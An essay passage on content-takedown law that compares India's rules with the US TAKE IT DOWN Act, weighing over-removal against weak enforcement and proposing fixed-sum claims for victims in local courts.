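The most common objection to statutes is over-removal, and the Meta figures support it. A bad John Doe order may take down a few thousand links, whereas a bad rule can remove millions of posts. But the objection is stronger against some rules than others. The Congress party's complaint concerns copying triggered by officials' notices, while a woman's complaint about a nude picture of herself carries far less risk of political misuse. Parliament could keep the rules for complaints like hers and require a court order for most copying triggered by officials' notices.

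The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a milder version of the same fault. It protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith, but gives the person who posted the image no procedure for getting it back. American copyright law has such a procedure and makes people liable for knowingly lying in a notice, so the omission would be easy to repair.

I worry more about weak enforcement. India's rules already gave platforms 24 hours to remove an impersonation when Meta left a copy of the Warikoo scam video up for months. Cutting the deadline to two hours does nothing about a platform that misses it by months. A platform that loses its safe harbour in theory faces no consequences until somebody sues, and most victims, unlike Warikoo, can't afford to.

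Neither country has given ordinary victims a good remedy. The American fine is large and applies to each violation, but only the FTC can seek it, and the agency has to choose among thousands of complaints. The law could instead let victims claim a fixed sum in a local court for each ignored request. They would not have to prove fame or lost licence fees, and a platform would have to pay long before it lost its safe harbour. People whose lawful posts were removed because someone lied would need an equal claim, or platforms would have even more reason to take everything down.
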